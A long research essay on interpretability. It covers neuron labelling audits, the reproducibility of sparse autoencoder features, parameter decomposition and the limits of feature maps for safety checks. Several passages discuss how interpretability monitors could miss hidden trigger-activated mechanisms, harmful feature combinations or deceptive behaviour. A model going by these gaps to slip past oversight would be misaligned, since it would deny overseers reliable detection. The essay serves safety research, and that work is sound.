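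GPT-2 XL hadn't changed when it was studied the second time, so better tools and a different standard must account for the whole rise from 1.7 to 70%. Modern models may account for some of the further rise to 90%, but we could only be sure if the two audits used the same criteria. Sampling error alone puts the GPT-2 XL figure between about 66 and 74%, and the choice of criteria probably matters more.

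Labelling all the neurons in a model was also possible before the essay. In 2024, the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its automated descriptions scored 0.61 on its own quality test, while human-written ones scored 0.55. The essay's new claim is therefore that good descriptions exist for most neurons, and that there is usually a reason for the apparent mixtures.

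Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

This objection is hard to settle with examples. Two researchers could agree on every activation of a neuron that is active on "iy" and "do it yourself", yet one could call that a single function with an offshoot while the other counts two meanings. For a safety team, it's more useful to ask whether the description predicts when the neuron will be active and what happens next.

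Cammarata also reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper. If those results hold, neuron labelling works on models far larger than any with a published map of every layer.

### Tests of the neuron descriptions

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. They tested three ways neurons could be a poor unit of study. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, they might respond to inputs too varied to describe briefly, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

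They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on every token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. That increase still matters, because doubling a model's training compute typically lowers its loss by just a few percent. But the result suggests that strongly active neurons account for most of what the experts contribute to the model's predictions. Their activity is also the easiest to describe.

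To find out what each neuron does, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped similar cases into modes. One neuron was mostly about Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, although some were genuinely polysemantic. This partly answers the complaint about loose definitions, because the method counts a neuron's roles by how the network uses the neuron rather than by whether a person can see a resemblance between cases.

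Agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied and tested it by experiment. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the neuron's real activity reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. Passages written from the descriptions could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

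The 95% figure sounds better than it is, because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron were active only on tax fraud, the vaguer label "tax" would probably pass, since few random passages are about tax. Predicting the strength of individual activations is a harder test, and 73% is a good result. But the 73% covers only strong activations, so a monitor that relied on the descriptions could overlook a behaviour that many weak activations produce together.

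The first substantial outside check, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), came out on 28 November. It covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%.

Larger models needed more neurons per token, though these were a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the other three families with enough sizes to compare, the number rose by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

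The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token, while the Sonnet dictionaries used fewer than 300 features per token. The comparison is unfair to neurons, because those dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, while the Gemma test allowed only a small rise in loss. Still, a model can be hard to follow even when labels are inexpensive, because accounting for nearly everything it does on one token would mean combining hundreds of thousands of them.

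inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure leaves out some active neurons. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Including it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together instead of separately by layer would bring that down to 12% for the same loss.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens among experts. A neuron in an expert that mostly receives computer code will look like a code neuron whatever it does. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. The 90% figure, which is central to the debate, had no outside replication, because a labelling study to test it had not yet been done.

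### Neurons in combination

Better labels wouldn't resolve another of Nanda's concerns. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. Both labels could be correct without mentioning what the combination means.

There are far too many possible combinations to check. Qwen3-32B's 3.3 million poles form more than five trillion pairs, and many behaviours probably involve more than two poles. Researchers therefore have to find the combinations a model uses.

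*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for such groups without deciding beforehand what they should do. A group counts as necessary if removing it substantially changes the model's next-token predictions, and as sufficient if the predictions stay about the same when the researchers keep it and remove the other neurons in the same layers. In one case, the researchers removed all the neurons in six layers except six and another four that are always active, and the prediction stayed largely the same. The median KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, was 0.053 (zero means no difference).

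The same paper describes earlier work that found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out base-10 addition. As inneratom-ai notes, Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and accurate. So a few neurons can account for some behaviours, but the search for groups left many prompts unexplained. It isn't clear how much of this is due to limits of the method and how much is because those computations really are spread over many neurons.

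Small circuits also make the unexplained poles in Qwen3-32B more worrying. Even the low estimate of 66,000 poles would be enough to form more than 2,000 separate groups the size of the addition circuit. There is no evidence that harmful behaviour is more common among these poles than elsewhere, but a high percentage of labelled neurons doesn't rule it out.

Theory doesn't settle whether each concept should have its own neuron. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data and the neurons, the best code does give each concept its own neuron. When there are too few neurons for that, its analysis leads to codes that spread concepts over many neurons, and it uses this result to explain why SAEs work. By this account, whether a network's neurons each represent one concept depends on how many concepts the network has to represent. Cammarata's small image models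 seem to be a counterexample, since they learned broader concepts when they had too few neurons.

Clean neurons wouldn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model, either. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several features. Two features at right angles, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), fit into two neurons without superposition, yet each neuron responds to both. Conversely, Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons all write to a residual stream of only 5,120 numbers, or 320 neurons per number, so their output directions must overlap even if every neuron responds to only one feature. A later layer may also respond to a direction that hundreds of neurons each contribute to slightly, and no single neuron's label would describe that direction.

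There is some evidence of this in older networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image model, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The most important components gave a more complete account of the network than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reasonably reply that AlexNet's design was at fault. The result would be stronger evidence if it also held in a modern language model.

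### Breaking up the weights

Neurons also leave out attention. Parameter decomposition is meant to cover attention as well, by dividing the model's weights into simple parts. Each part reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. A weight matrix *W* is then a sum of such parts,

$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

where **v**꜀ is the direction that part *c* reads and **u**꜀ is the one it writes. Here is a small invented matrix split in this way:

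$$\begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 0.2\\ -0.2 & 1.4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for French. On the input (3, 4), the first part reads a strength of 5 and writes (5, 5). The second part reads 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 and writes nothing, so a researcher could delete it without changing the output for this input. This division into two parts isn't visible in any one of the four original weights.

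One can split any matrix in many ways, and most of them would be meaningless. The training objective favours a split in which the model needs only a few parts for each input. For one matrix, a typical version is

$$L = \Big\|W-\sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}\Big\|^2 + \alpha D + \beta\sum_c g_c(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term makes the parts add up to the original weights. In the last term, *g*꜀ is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how necessary part *c* is for the model's output on input **x**, and the penalty keeps the number of necessary parts small. *D* measures how much the model's output changes when the training procedure weakens the supposedly unnecessary parts by random amounts. If the output changes a lot, the estimates were wrong. α and β set the balance between the terms.

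Early work tested this approach on toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Goodfire lists two later papers by Bushnaq and colleagues, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* from June 2025 and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* from May 2026. Judging by their titles, the research has moved from making decomposition practical to applying it to language models.

The compute needed at frontier scale would depend mainly on the number of parts. If a square matrix has as many parts as rows, running it in decomposed form takes about twice as many multiplications as running it normally, and with ten times as many parts it takes about 20 times as many. With one part per row, training a decomposition of the invented frontier model on 10 billion tokens would take roughly 1.4 × 10²² operations, or 0.2% of the compute used to train the model. That includes one ordinary run and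 one decomposed run per token, but not the smaller networks that estimate which parts the model needs.

At seven matrices per layer, the model would have about 7 million parts, and labelling them would cost around $10,000. The total is much lower than the cost of a wide dictionary for every layer. But the estimate assumes that one part per row is enough and that a decomposition can be trained on the same amount of text as a dictionary, and neither assumption is known to hold for a model of this size.

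Rare behaviour may be the hardest test of the second assumption. The parts have to add up to the original weights, so together they must include any mechanism that the model uses only after a secret trigger. But if the trigger never appears in the training text, nothing in the objective separates that mechanism from the others, and it could end up scattered across many parts with harmless labels.

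## Whether there is a complete list of features to find

A developer who says that a map covers 80% of a model's features is dividing by a total. For neurons, anyone with the model's weights can count the poles. For features, nobody has a count, and there may be nothing definite to count. A total makes sense only if four things are true:

1. Each activation is the sum of a few entries from one fixed list of directions.
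2. No other list describes the activations equally well.
3. Dictionaries learn entries from this list, rather than mixtures or fragments of them.
4. Researchers can work out how long the list is.

If several lists of features described a model's activations equally well, two teams could each claim to have mapped, say, 80% of the model and have few features in common.

### The case for a fixed list

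Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that each activation is a sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed list, each with its own strength, and prove that the list is unique under certain conditions. The directions must be distinct enough that the strengths can be recovered from the sum, and every combination of *K* directions must occur in many different proportions. Any other list that describes every activation exactly, with no more directions in total and no more active at once, is then the same list in a different order. A shorter list must use at least twice as many active directions for some activations.

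For example, suppose the activations are points in a plane, and every point lies on one of three rays from the origin. If only one feature can be active at a time, the only three directions that can rebuild every point exactly are those of the rays.

Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small for the whole list still learns real entries, starting with the most common. But the guarantee is weak. If the *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^−1.5, making the dictionary 1,000 times as wide raises the guaranteed number of real entries only tenfold. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more real entries than the guaranteed number.

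To test the theory, the researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in all five larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal components.

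This is good evidence that many common features are more than accidents of training. But 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the widest dictionary, and we learn little from it about the other 98%. The activations inside a model that writes text may also behave differently from the output of an embedding model.

### Same data, different seeds

If there is one list and SAEs learn it, two SAEs trained on the same data should find mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE.

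Two 131,000-feature dictionaries for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Two 32,768-feature dictionaries for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Longer training and the older L1 penalty both increased the overlap. Wider dictionaries overlapped less, so a developer can't expect to fix the mismatch by adding width.

The overlap between dictionaries doesn't give a reliable estimate of the total number of features. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. By the same method, if both Pythia dictionaries were random samples from one list, their 42% overlap would mean a list of about 78,000 features, and only about 1% of one dictionary's features would be missing from eight others. But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the rest, so the features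 don't all have the same chance of turning up. The share unique to one SAE also seemed to level off well above zero as they added seeds.

Many of the unmatched features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a test where the average was 0.72. The nearest feature in another SAE was about characters inside longer words. A developer who trained only that SAE would not have known that the country-name feature was missing.

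In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature in one SAE had a match in the other 95. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The average chance of reappearing was about 75% under a looser test that compares only decoder directions.

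Deleting stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than deleting unstable ones. This was true even though the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features, to make up for their being active less often. The unstable features tended to be about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

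As a group, the unstable features from each run occupied much the same region of activation space, but each SAE divided that region differently. The region is therefore a real part of the model, but the number of features in it is determined by how the SAE divides it, not by the model.

The unstable features could still matter for safety, because a feature for a rare but dangerous concept would also have little effect on average predictions.

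### Features that split and features with gaps

The count also depends on width, because a wide dictionary often replaces a general feature with several specific ones. Peng and colleagues tracked this for inputs beginning with "a". In a 512-feature dictionary, one feature was active on at least 88% of the inputs for each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a 2,048-feature dictionary, the corresponding feature was still active on all the "ah" inputs but on only 24 to 39% of the inputs for each of the other prefixes, which now had their own features.

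A general feature can fail to activate on some inputs it should cover, a problem called absorption. Suppose the direction for "begins with L" is (1, 0) and the direction for "lion" is (0, 1). The word "lion" then has the activation (1, 1), which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs two active features to reconstruct. If the SAE instead learns (1, 1), scaled to length 1, as its direction for "lion", it needs only one. Training favors this because the reconstruction is just as good and uses fewer features, but the "begins with L" feature is now inactive on "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in the Gemma Scope SAEs and found more of it in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features.

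A gap like this is hard to notice from a label. The passages that activate the feature most strongly all begin with L, so "begins with L" looks like the right description.

Leask and colleagues (2025) ran two further tests in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. In one, they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete, while others could only replace features it already had. In the other, they trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. Features in large dictionaries often broke down into combinations of features from smaller ones, as a feature for French recipes might break down into French and cooking. A dictionary ten times as wide can therefore contain far fewer than ten times as many separate concepts.

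Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a general feature lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is wide enough to hold it alongside the specific ones. They tested this with letter prefixes, places and biological species. On average, features at every level of these hierarchies were easiest to find in the two widest dictionaries, with 65,536 and 131,072 features. The feature for the prefix "a" got worse at medium widths and then recovered.

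The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest. This suggests that much splitting comes from allowing too few active features, and doesn't show that the list is arbitrary. In practice, though, nobody knows the right number of active features for a real model, and different choices give different dictionaries.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts have no natural division into separate features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures lie along smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds, in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model seems to use the curve.

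If activations lie on a circle and only one feature can be active at a time, four evenly spaced directions leave 18% of the squared length unexplained, eight leave 5%, and sixteen leave 1.3%. Adding more directions always reduces the error, so there is no correct number. There is also no correct set of directions, because rotating all of them by ten degrees gives exactly the same average error. Two SAEs could therefore learn quite different features for the same circle and describe it equally well.

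Bhalla and colleagues describe two tidy ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It can use a small fixed group of features that together span the whole shape, or it can tile the shape with features that each cover one patch. They found that real SAEs mix the two in a fragmented way. They propose treating whole shapes as the basic unit, and look for them by finding groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. A count of shapes might be more stable than a count of directions, but some features play several roles, which the researchers say makes the grouping unreliable.

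Tiling could also waste most of a very wide dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, assume that an SAE assigns its features wherever they reduce the loss most. Suppose the *i*th most common concept has a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and the error on a manifold falls as *n*^−β when the SAE gives it *n* features. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts the SAE finds, *D*, grows in proportion to its width *N*. If β is smaller,

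$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a dictionary 100 times as wide captures only 40 times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up most of a 100-million-feature dictionary, which captured only 3 million concepts.

Researchers don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. The circle would be harmless, because doubling the number of features cuts its error by a factor of about four, which makes β about 2. Shapes with more dimensions can have a much smaller β. Total error follows a power law in both cases, so measuring it doesn't show which one applies. GPT-4's exponent of 0.22, for example, could be either α or β.

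Michaud and colleagues also found that when their artificial points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, the SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra features. If real manifolds are like that, tiling may waste little of the dictionary.

### Good labels on random networks

SAEs find easily labelled features even in networks that have learned nothing, so the share of a dictionary's features with good labels is a weak substitute for knowing the total number of features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting models, and had a language model label 100 features from each SAE.

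For Pythia-6.9B, the label scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. In smaller models, the trained version scored higher. Scores were close to chance only in a control where the researchers fed a trained model random noise instead of words.

This is probably because a random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time. Text is full of words that are rare but easy to describe, so an SAE can learn a feature for "serendipity" even if the network has no concept of it. However, Heap and colleagues found that in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in the random models they mostly responded to only one or a few.

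Even if a high share of the features have good labels, the map may describe the text the model processes rather than the model itself. To find out which it describes, researchers have to check whether changing a feature changes what the model does.

### The error that more width doesn't remove

If every activation were a sum of a few entries from a list, a wide enough dictionary should rebuild activations almost perfectly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by studying the errors of the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries.

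They fitted a linear function that predicts an SAE's error from the original activation. It predicted about half of the error, although the share ranged from 15 to 72% depending on the dictionary. Missing features should be in this predictable part, because their directions remain in the error, as the direction for French did in the earlier example, and a linear function can detect them.

The unpredictable part, which they call nonlinear error, behaved differently. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, it stayed about the same however wide the dictionary was. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features per token, the total unexplained share of the variance followed

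$$E(n) \approx 2.71\,n^{-0.317} + 0.186$$

This gives 31% for a dictionary of 16,000 features, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. The last figure is an extrapolation, but the floor of 18.6% is close to the 17.7% that OpenAI's formula gives for GPT-4. Nonlinear error accounts for about 12 of those 18.6 percentage points. Most of the error that remains at a million features would therefore still be there at a billion.

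Engels and colleagues found that the remainder, the nonlinear error, harmed the model's predictions about as much, for its size, as the predictable part. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error alone reconstructed it poorly and had less interpretable features. The model apparently uses something in this error that a longer list of directions doesn't capture well.

Some of this error may come from the SAE itself. Allowing more active features lowered the nonlinear error, and so did using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers, so a better method might lower the error floor. Until one does, a developer can't assume that the missing part of a reconstruction consists of rare features that a wider dictionary would find.

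### A stable core hidden by massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) strengthened the evidence for a core of reproducible features by explaining why the features that seemed most important were often the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by how much the model's loss rose when they set the feature to zero. In the five worst-affected models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

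The cause was a few enormous activation values that models produce on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. These can make a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), account for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations.

Suppose PC1 is (1, 0, 0) and an activation is (100, 3, 4). An SAE could reconstruct the 100 with one feature along PC1. It could also use two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each at a strength of 83.3, because their first coordinates then add up to 100 and their second coordinates cancel. Training a TopK SAE does little to favor the single feature as long as the SAE stays within its limit on active features, so different seeds settle on different combinations.

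If a researcher deletes one of the two features, the other is no longer cancelled out, which leaves an error of about 67 in the second number, where the true value was only 3. The model's predictions get much worse, so the deleted feature looks very important even though it represents nothing in particular.

The correction takes PC1 out of the SAE's job. If **v**₁ is a vector of length 1 along PC1, and **x** is the activation after subtracting the average, the SAE trains on

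$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{v}_1 \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_1$$

In the example, **x**′ is (0, 3, 4). After the SAE rebuilds this vector, the researchers add the PC1 part back and pass the result to the language model.

| Share of features with a match in another run | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 most important, all affected models | 4 to 39.5% | 73 to 99.5% |
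| 50 most important, Pythia-1.4B, middle layer | 8% | 92% |
| 50 most important, Gemma-2-9B (little affected) | 92% | 94.5% |

Across the whole dictionary, however, the share stayed between 44% and 68%. The correction changed which features ranked as important but did not make the rest match across dictionaries.

Delisle and Tan got a similar result from the original dictionaries by dropping features that partly point along PC1 before ranking the rest. This removed at most 4% of the features, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 had a match, so the original dictionaries already contained the reproducible features.

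These dictionaries are fairly small, with four features for each number in the activation, and were trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. The top 50 features in a wide dictionary might be less stable, and a ranking based on Wikipedia may leave out features that matter in conversations. Reproducible features also don't necessarily give good control over behaviour. When the researchers used features from the corrected rankings to switch a model between "is" and "are", only 2 to 38% of attempts worked on three affected models, up from 0% with the original rankings.

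Massive activations also distort explained variance. If an SAE reconstructs (100, 3, 4) as (100, 2, 3), and the average activation is zero, it explains 99.98% of the variance but leaves 8% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In the researchers' Qwen-2.5-7B dictionaries, the reported score was 99.96%, but 33% of the variance outside PC1 was unexplained. The published Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries are barely affected, so this doesn't undermine the earlier findings about their error.

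### How reliable the benchmarks are

Developers usually use a suite of tests called SAEBench to compare dictionaries. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its tests by running them repeatedly on the same SAE, tracking their scores during training, and, where possible, comparing their scores with the truth on artificial data whose features are known.

Two of the six tests failed. One, which resembles the experiment with professors and nurses, measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when a researcher deletes a few features. The other measures whether deleting the features for one class leaves other classes unaffected. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

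The most reliable test was the set of 113 classification tasks that chanind-goodfire used to check low-precision training. With five features per task, the scores of two dictionaries tested once each need to differ by about 0.008 for the difference to be meaningful. Scores for automatic labels need to differ by about 0.016. These label scores are fairly repeatable, but Chanin couldn't check them against known features because the artificial data contains no language. The random-network experiment suggests that a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing.

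Even good tests often missed small improvements. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design from three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. The better benchmarks can therefore detect a large difference in quality, but none measures what share of a model's features a dictionary has found.

### Measures that don't need a total

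The common features look real, since many of them recur across seeds, widths and training texts. The number of other features found depends on the seed, the width and how many features are allowed to be active, so a claim to have found 80% of all features currently has no clear meaning, though 100% is well defined for three narrower measures.

| Measure | What 100% would mean | What it can miss |
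|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts as well from the reconstruction as from the original activation | Rare behaviour with little effect on average loss |
| Important features reproduced | Every feature above a chosen rank has a match in another run | Features below that rank, and any that every run fails to learn |
| Recall on a known list | Every concept on the list has a feature that detects it | Concepts that nobody put on the list |

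Loss recovered is the best of these for judging how much of the model's ordinary behaviour a dictionary preserves. It requires no assumption about how many features there are. Explained variance can serve a similar purpose if developers first remove any direction that dominates the activations.

Reproducibility is useful because a feature that appears in only one run may be an accident of that run. Choi and colleagues found some support for this measure on artificial data, where agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with how well the dictionaries recovered the true directions. Real activations have no known true directions to check against, and two runs can share the same mistake. Developers should report the rank cutoff and the matching rule, because the massive-activations study found very different rates for the top 50 and for the whole dictionary. The amount of training text also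 matters, because longer training increased the overlap between Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries.

Recall comes closest to what a safety team needs, and a team can measure it the way the London boroughs test did. If a team lists 200 dangerous biological agents and techniques, and the dictionary has features for 120 of them, recall on the list is 60%. If the 200 were a random sample from a longer list, recall on the longer list would probably be between 53% and 67%.

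Because of absorption, once the team finds a feature with the right label, it should also collect many passages that mention the concept and check how often the feature is active on them. A feature for a toxin might be active in 95% of the passages but never when the text gives the toxin's chemical formula. The team would count that feature as found if it checked only the label, but a monitor that relied on it would miss the passages that give the formula.

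## Which safety questions a partial map can answer

A safety team that has measured recall on a list of dangerous concepts knows how many of them its dictionary can detect. Whether that's enough depends on what the team wants to know. It may ask whether a listed concept is active in a conversation, why the model gave a particular answer, or whether the model contains something harmful that isn't on anyone's list. The most ambitious aim is an absence claim, a statement that the model contains nothing of the kind.

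### The coverage each question needs

| Question | What the team has to cover | What a partial map can show |
|---|---|---|
| Is this known concept active now? | One concept, in every form in which it may appear | Yes or no, with error rates the team can measure |
| What caused this output? | Most of the computation behind that one output | That certain features contributed, if an experiment confirms it |
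| Does the model contain something harmful that nobody has named? | Enough to include a recognisable part of it | Yes, if the team finds something |
| Can we say it contains nothing of the kind? | Every concept, layer and mechanism that could matter | Only that it is less likely than before |

A monitor for a known concept mostly needs to cover the different forms in which that concept appears in inputs. A monitor for nerve agents has to recognise mentions of them in Hindi, in slang and in chemical notation, but it doesn't need features for poetry or football. The team can collect labelled examples, measure how often the monitor is wrong, and decide whether that error rate is acceptable. A probe will often detect the concept better than a map.

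To explain one output, the team needs to cover only the computation in the run that produced it. The error nodes in an attribution graph show roughly how much of that computation the map leaves out.

Finding an unnamed danger and ruling one out may involve the same search, but ruling one out requires far more coverage. An inspector who finds one cracked beam has shown that a bridge is unsafe, however few beams she has checked. To show that no beam is cracked, she has to check every one with a method that doesn't miss cracks.

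### A behaviour that uses five features

Suppose a map includes 60% of the features relevant to some subject, and a harmful behaviour uses five of them. If each feature is missing independently, the map includes at least one of the five with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, but all five with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A map with large gaps could therefore be nearly as good as a full one for noticing the behaviour, but a poor guide to how it works.

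The gaps probably aren't independent, though. Dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, and a behaviour that appears only in unusual situations may rely on several rare features. Suppose five in every seven relevant features are common, and the map holds 80% of the common ones but only 10% of the rare ones. Overall coverage is still 60%, but if the behaviour uses five rare features, the map will hold at least one of them only 41% of the time.

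The table also includes a simpler kind of dependence, in which the map sometimes holds either all five features or none of them.

| Gaps in the map | At least one visible | All five visible |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99% | 8% |
| All or none, half the time | 79% | 34% |
| All or none, every time | 60% | 60% |
| Independent, but all five features are rare | 41% | 0.001% |

Someone also has to recognise a visible feature as a sign of trouble. The sarcasm features behind GPT-4o's malicious advice would have looked harmless to most reviewers. If a reviewer recognises only one visible feature in four, the 99% in the top row falls to 56%, and the 41% in the bottom row falls to 12%.

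These inputs are all invented, and I don't know of any measurement of how strongly gaps cluster in a real dictionary. But with an average recall of 60%, the chance of detection could be anywhere from small to nearly certain, so a team should report recall on rare concepts separately.

### Explaining one output

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help to explain behaviour. An investigator agent first looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts. For each case, it edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

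The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also make five calls to an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or an activation oracle. None of these versions did better than the one that only read the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

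The tools sometimes helped. In the Gemma case, the NLA described the model as generating a random number between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the predictor see that the parameter names were causing the behaviour. But other outputs were irrelevant or misleading, and cancelled out these gains. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never the causal link between them.

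Most of the behaviours were simple, and a model may represent more sophisticated ones more clearly. The comparison also left out attribution graphs, a method for tracing causes. Still, it's discouraging that the tools added nothing where the answer could be checked. A team that suspects a cause based on a feature map should test it by changing the prompt or the activations, as OpenAI did when it steered GPT-4o with persona features.

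### Checking every feature

In their 2022 study of superposition, Elhage and colleagues hoped that a list of all of a model's features would help researchers show that certain behaviours, such as deliberate deception, could never occur. The argument for this idea, called enumerative safety, is that a harmful mechanism must be made of features, so if a reviewer reads the label of every feature and finds nothing dangerous, the model contains no such mechanism. This argument depends on several assumptions.

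Harmful mechanisms have to consist of features that the dictionary can represent. The error that remains in very wide dictionaries casts doubt on this.

The list also has to be complete, and SAE features have no known total to check it against. Neurons have a known total, but a list of them leaves out attention, and Cammarata's team could not yet explain some of the neurons it audited.

The reviewer then has to recognise danger from a label, which may be too broad or omit a rare and more worrying use of the feature. Language models can read millions of labels, so the amount of reading is less of an obstacle than it was. But a model that mislabelled a feature may well make the same mistake when reviewing it.

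The danger also has to be visible in single features. If it appears only in a combination of features, as in Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks, every label could be accurate and sound harmless, and there are far too many combinations to review.

Finally, the model that people use has to be the one the team examined. A reader of Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) pointed out that deployed agents may one day keep learning as they work, which would make any map outdated. Nanda wasn't very worried, because he expected a map to break only if the extra learning used a sizeable fraction of the original training compute, and in that case a developer could afford to retrain the dictionary. He may be right about the dictionary's general quality, but a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to make GPT-4o misaligned, so the team would need to repeat its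 review of active features much more often.

If a team is 90% confident in each of these five conditions and thinks they are independent, it can be only about 59% confident that all five hold. To be 99.9% confident in the conclusion, it would need to be about 99.98% confident in each condition.

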